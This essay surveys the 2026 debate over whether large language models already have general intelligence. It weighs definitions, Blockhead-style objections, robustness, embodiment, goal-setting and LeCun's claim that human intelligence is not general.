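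Chen and colleagues answer the objection about text by saying that language is humanity's most powerful tool for compressing knowledge about reality. They also hold that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The taxi experiments suggest that this is not enough, because some of those networks failed after a detour. A defender could accept this and require correct predictions across a wide range of changed circumstances.

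In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), a discussion of the article, Brian Leiter gives an example of knowledge that text leaves out. Judges sometimes decide cases partly for political or economic reasons that they never mention in their written opinions. A model that learns from those opinions therefore reasons like a law student, not a judge. Another participant answers that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Judges' hidden reasons are also discussed in other texts, since Leiter's position, legal realism, has a large literature.

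Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models learn slowly by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply therefore assumes that intelligence is what a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

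The table compares these definitions with the one in the affirmative argument, for a model that has learned only from text.

| Definition | What it demands | How a text-trained model fares |
|---|---|---|
| The affirmative argument | Starting with little and gaining rich competence by exploring an environment | Gains broad competence, but does not explore during pretraining in the ordinary sense |
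| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Probably beats narrow systems; nobody can calculate its score, and there is no pass mark |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Learns some tasks from a few examples, but only after a vast amount of training |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Cannot score more than 80 out of 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Strong on breadth; the leading models, on which their case rests, have trained on more than text |

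### Whether behaviour is enough evidence

Many critics deny that behaviour can establish intelligence. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough lookup table, like Blockhead, could do any task that consists of reading and typing, yet would not be intelligent.

Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that size is irrelevant. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could behave in the right way, how large it would have to be is an open question, and he thinks language models show that it can be fairly small.

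His example shows that intelligence cannot simply be a matter of behaviour, unless we are willing to call the table intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula would give a high score to a table whose entries earned high rewards. But the example does not show that language models are unintelligent. The table can reply without working anything out only because someone has stored every reply in advance. A language model is far too small to store them all, so it has to produce most of its replies in some other way, and whether that way should be called intelligent is still an open question.

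Maudlin also argues that we can reasonably infer intelligence from clever behaviour in someone we know has a human brain, but that the inference is weaker for a language model because we know engineers built it. Similarly, a glance is usually enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if people have been making convincing imitations. This argument is a good reason not to treat people and language models alike, and a reason to count evidence from inside models, such as the representation of the board that researchers found in the Othello network.

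In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to build a system to produce the outward signs of thought and then test it for those signs. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, because a model trained on human writing will sound human whether or not it thinks, but a weaker one to results that don't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same is true of a machine that produces a proof the Lean proof checker accepts.

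In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, but engineers know that language models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", which he considers a sufficient explanation of what they do. He thinks researchers could establish general intelligence only by finding behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

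However, token prediction describes what training rewards, not how a trained network solves a problem. The description fits both a network that has learned to add and one that has memorised some sums. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even a complete account would not settle whether the models are intelligent. Vannacci's standard would exclude any system that we fully understood, but few would conclude that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of nerve cells.

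His point is stronger when a behaviour has a simpler explanation. A chatbot may describe its feelings because people describe theirs in its training text, and we need no further explanation. A correct answer to an unpublished physics problem has no equally simple explanation.

### Robustness and uneven ability

In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the *Nature* article. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models on similar questions, so high scores are poor evidence of such competence. Marcus gives a longer version of the argument in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

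They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Nobody inferred that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings.

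Some of their evidence is out of date. In early 2026, they could reasonably say that AI's solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Lack of attention can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, since it was well known. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure is weak evidence about intelligence because it depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do.

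Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's point about robustness has held up better, since models with excellent benchmark scores still fall short on Epoch AI's office tasks. But they also claim that current systems fail to meet Legg and Hutter's definition, which sets no threshold. To show that these systems fall short, they would have to say how much robustness general intelligence requires and check that ordinary people have that much.

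Several participants at Leiter Reports worry that models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. Another replies that interpolation is hard to define for data with many dimensions. If a system has seen 100 examples, each with 1,000 independent measurements, the chance that a new example falls between the lowest and highest earlier values is 99/101 for any one measurement, but only about two in a billion for all 1,000. By this test, almost every new case lies outside the range of the examples. It is more useful to ask which differences from its examples a model can handle.

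In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes problems that language models did badly on. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

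People have uneven abilities too, and Chen and colleagues point out that they also have false memories and biases. Mitchell objects more specifically that one skill may not predict similar skills in a model, as it often can in people. A person who can solve an advanced problem can almost certainly solve an easy one, so an employer can use an examination of a few skills to judge many others. The same examination is much less informative about a model if its skills are not related in this way.

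*A Definition of AGI* cites studies in which many abilities of AI systems rose with the amount of computing used in pretraining. This implies that a model that beats another on one test will often beat it on others, but users can't predict from this which easy question a particular model will get wrong. The Apple experiment used models that are now old, so researchers would need to repeat it on current ones. Performance is still uneven, though, as the contrast between the physics problems and the office tasks shows.

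### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues regard the requirement that an intelligent system have a body as a bias in favour of humans. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.

At Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that this conflicts with their starting definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body. If humans set the standard, it is odd to call the standard biased for including something humans do. The radio alien might be intelligent and still not have general intelligence under that definition.

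Tying a knot or driving through traffic takes judgment as well as muscles, which weakens the possible reply that moving a body is not a cognitive task. The authors could also treat the opening definition as a rough guide, as they say they do, but they would then need a principle for deciding which human abilities to leave out. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it excludes six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 that includes smell and touch. *A Definition of AGI* states that it aims to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

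Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, argues that a body might matter to the mind because general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did this throughout his life, so he is a poor comparison for a system that has only ever received text. But an agent without a body can also adapt to feedback, for example by running a program, reading the error message and correcting the code. Conner's argument is therefore stronger against a base model than against the agents of 2026, although those agents still retain little of what they learn.

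Conner also thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A participant at Leiter Reports replies that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. The participant argues that if a user always does this, the generality belongs to the user and the model is only a versatile tool. Someone else answers that models already set themselves intermediate goals, and that companies avoid giving them lasting goals of their own because they want predictable products.

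Initiative is a different ability from judging which problem is worth attempting. We would still call someone intelligent if they worked brilliantly but only on request. Judging problems is harder to leave out of intelligence, because people can be good or bad at it. Chandra and colleagues' impression is that agents are bad at it in physics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises *A Definition of AGI* for not specifying whether performing well when prompted is enough, although acting independently is not among the definition's ten abilities.

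### Whether human intelligence is general

All these comparisons assume that people have general intelligence, which LeCun denies. In December 2025 he said human intelligence is highly specialised, and people think it is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. The number of possible tasks supports his view. Ten black or white pixels can form 1,024 different pictures. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to sort these pictures into two groups, and no brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of those ways.

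Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains, like large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything but would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

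Being able to compute anything in principle is too weak a standard for general intelligence, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can do that too. In the Daily Nous discussion, Kenny Easwaran notes that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does, which could make it much less intelligent. So Hassabis needs to rely on the many things people actually learn in a reasonable time, including chess, surgery and algebra, for which evolution did not specifically prepare them. LeCun can accept all this and still decline to call it general. If he is right about the word, nothing is generally intelligent, so the affirmative argument cannot show that language models are.

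### Disputes of fact and disputes over the word

Some of these disagreements are about what "general intelligence" means, so they would continue even if everyone had a complete record of what a model can do and how it does it. People could still differ over whether controlling a body is a cognitive task, whether slow learning makes a skilled system less intelligent, and whether a system that never acts unprompted can qualify.

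*Turing cycles* (2026) concludes that the main problem with the *Nature* article is the question it asks. It also objects that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were interchangeable. The second term has acquired meanings that have little to do with the mind. *A Definition of AGI* mentions a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. A system could meet that definition without being broadly intelligent, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions, and a broadly intelligent system could fail to meet it.

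Other disagreements are about what models do, so they would end if we had the record. It would show whether irrelevant details still mislead the newest models, how much practice a model needs in a field its developer left out of training, and whether a model uses the same methods in different fields or a separate collection of tricks in each.

Researchers could test a model by giving it an unfamiliar job with the instructions and records a new employee would get. If current models have the flexible competence that Chen and colleagues attribute to them, the model should soon do the job about as well as the employee. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus would expect it to keep failing whenever the work departed from what its developers had prepared it for. The test doesn't require researchers to agree on what to call a model that passes.
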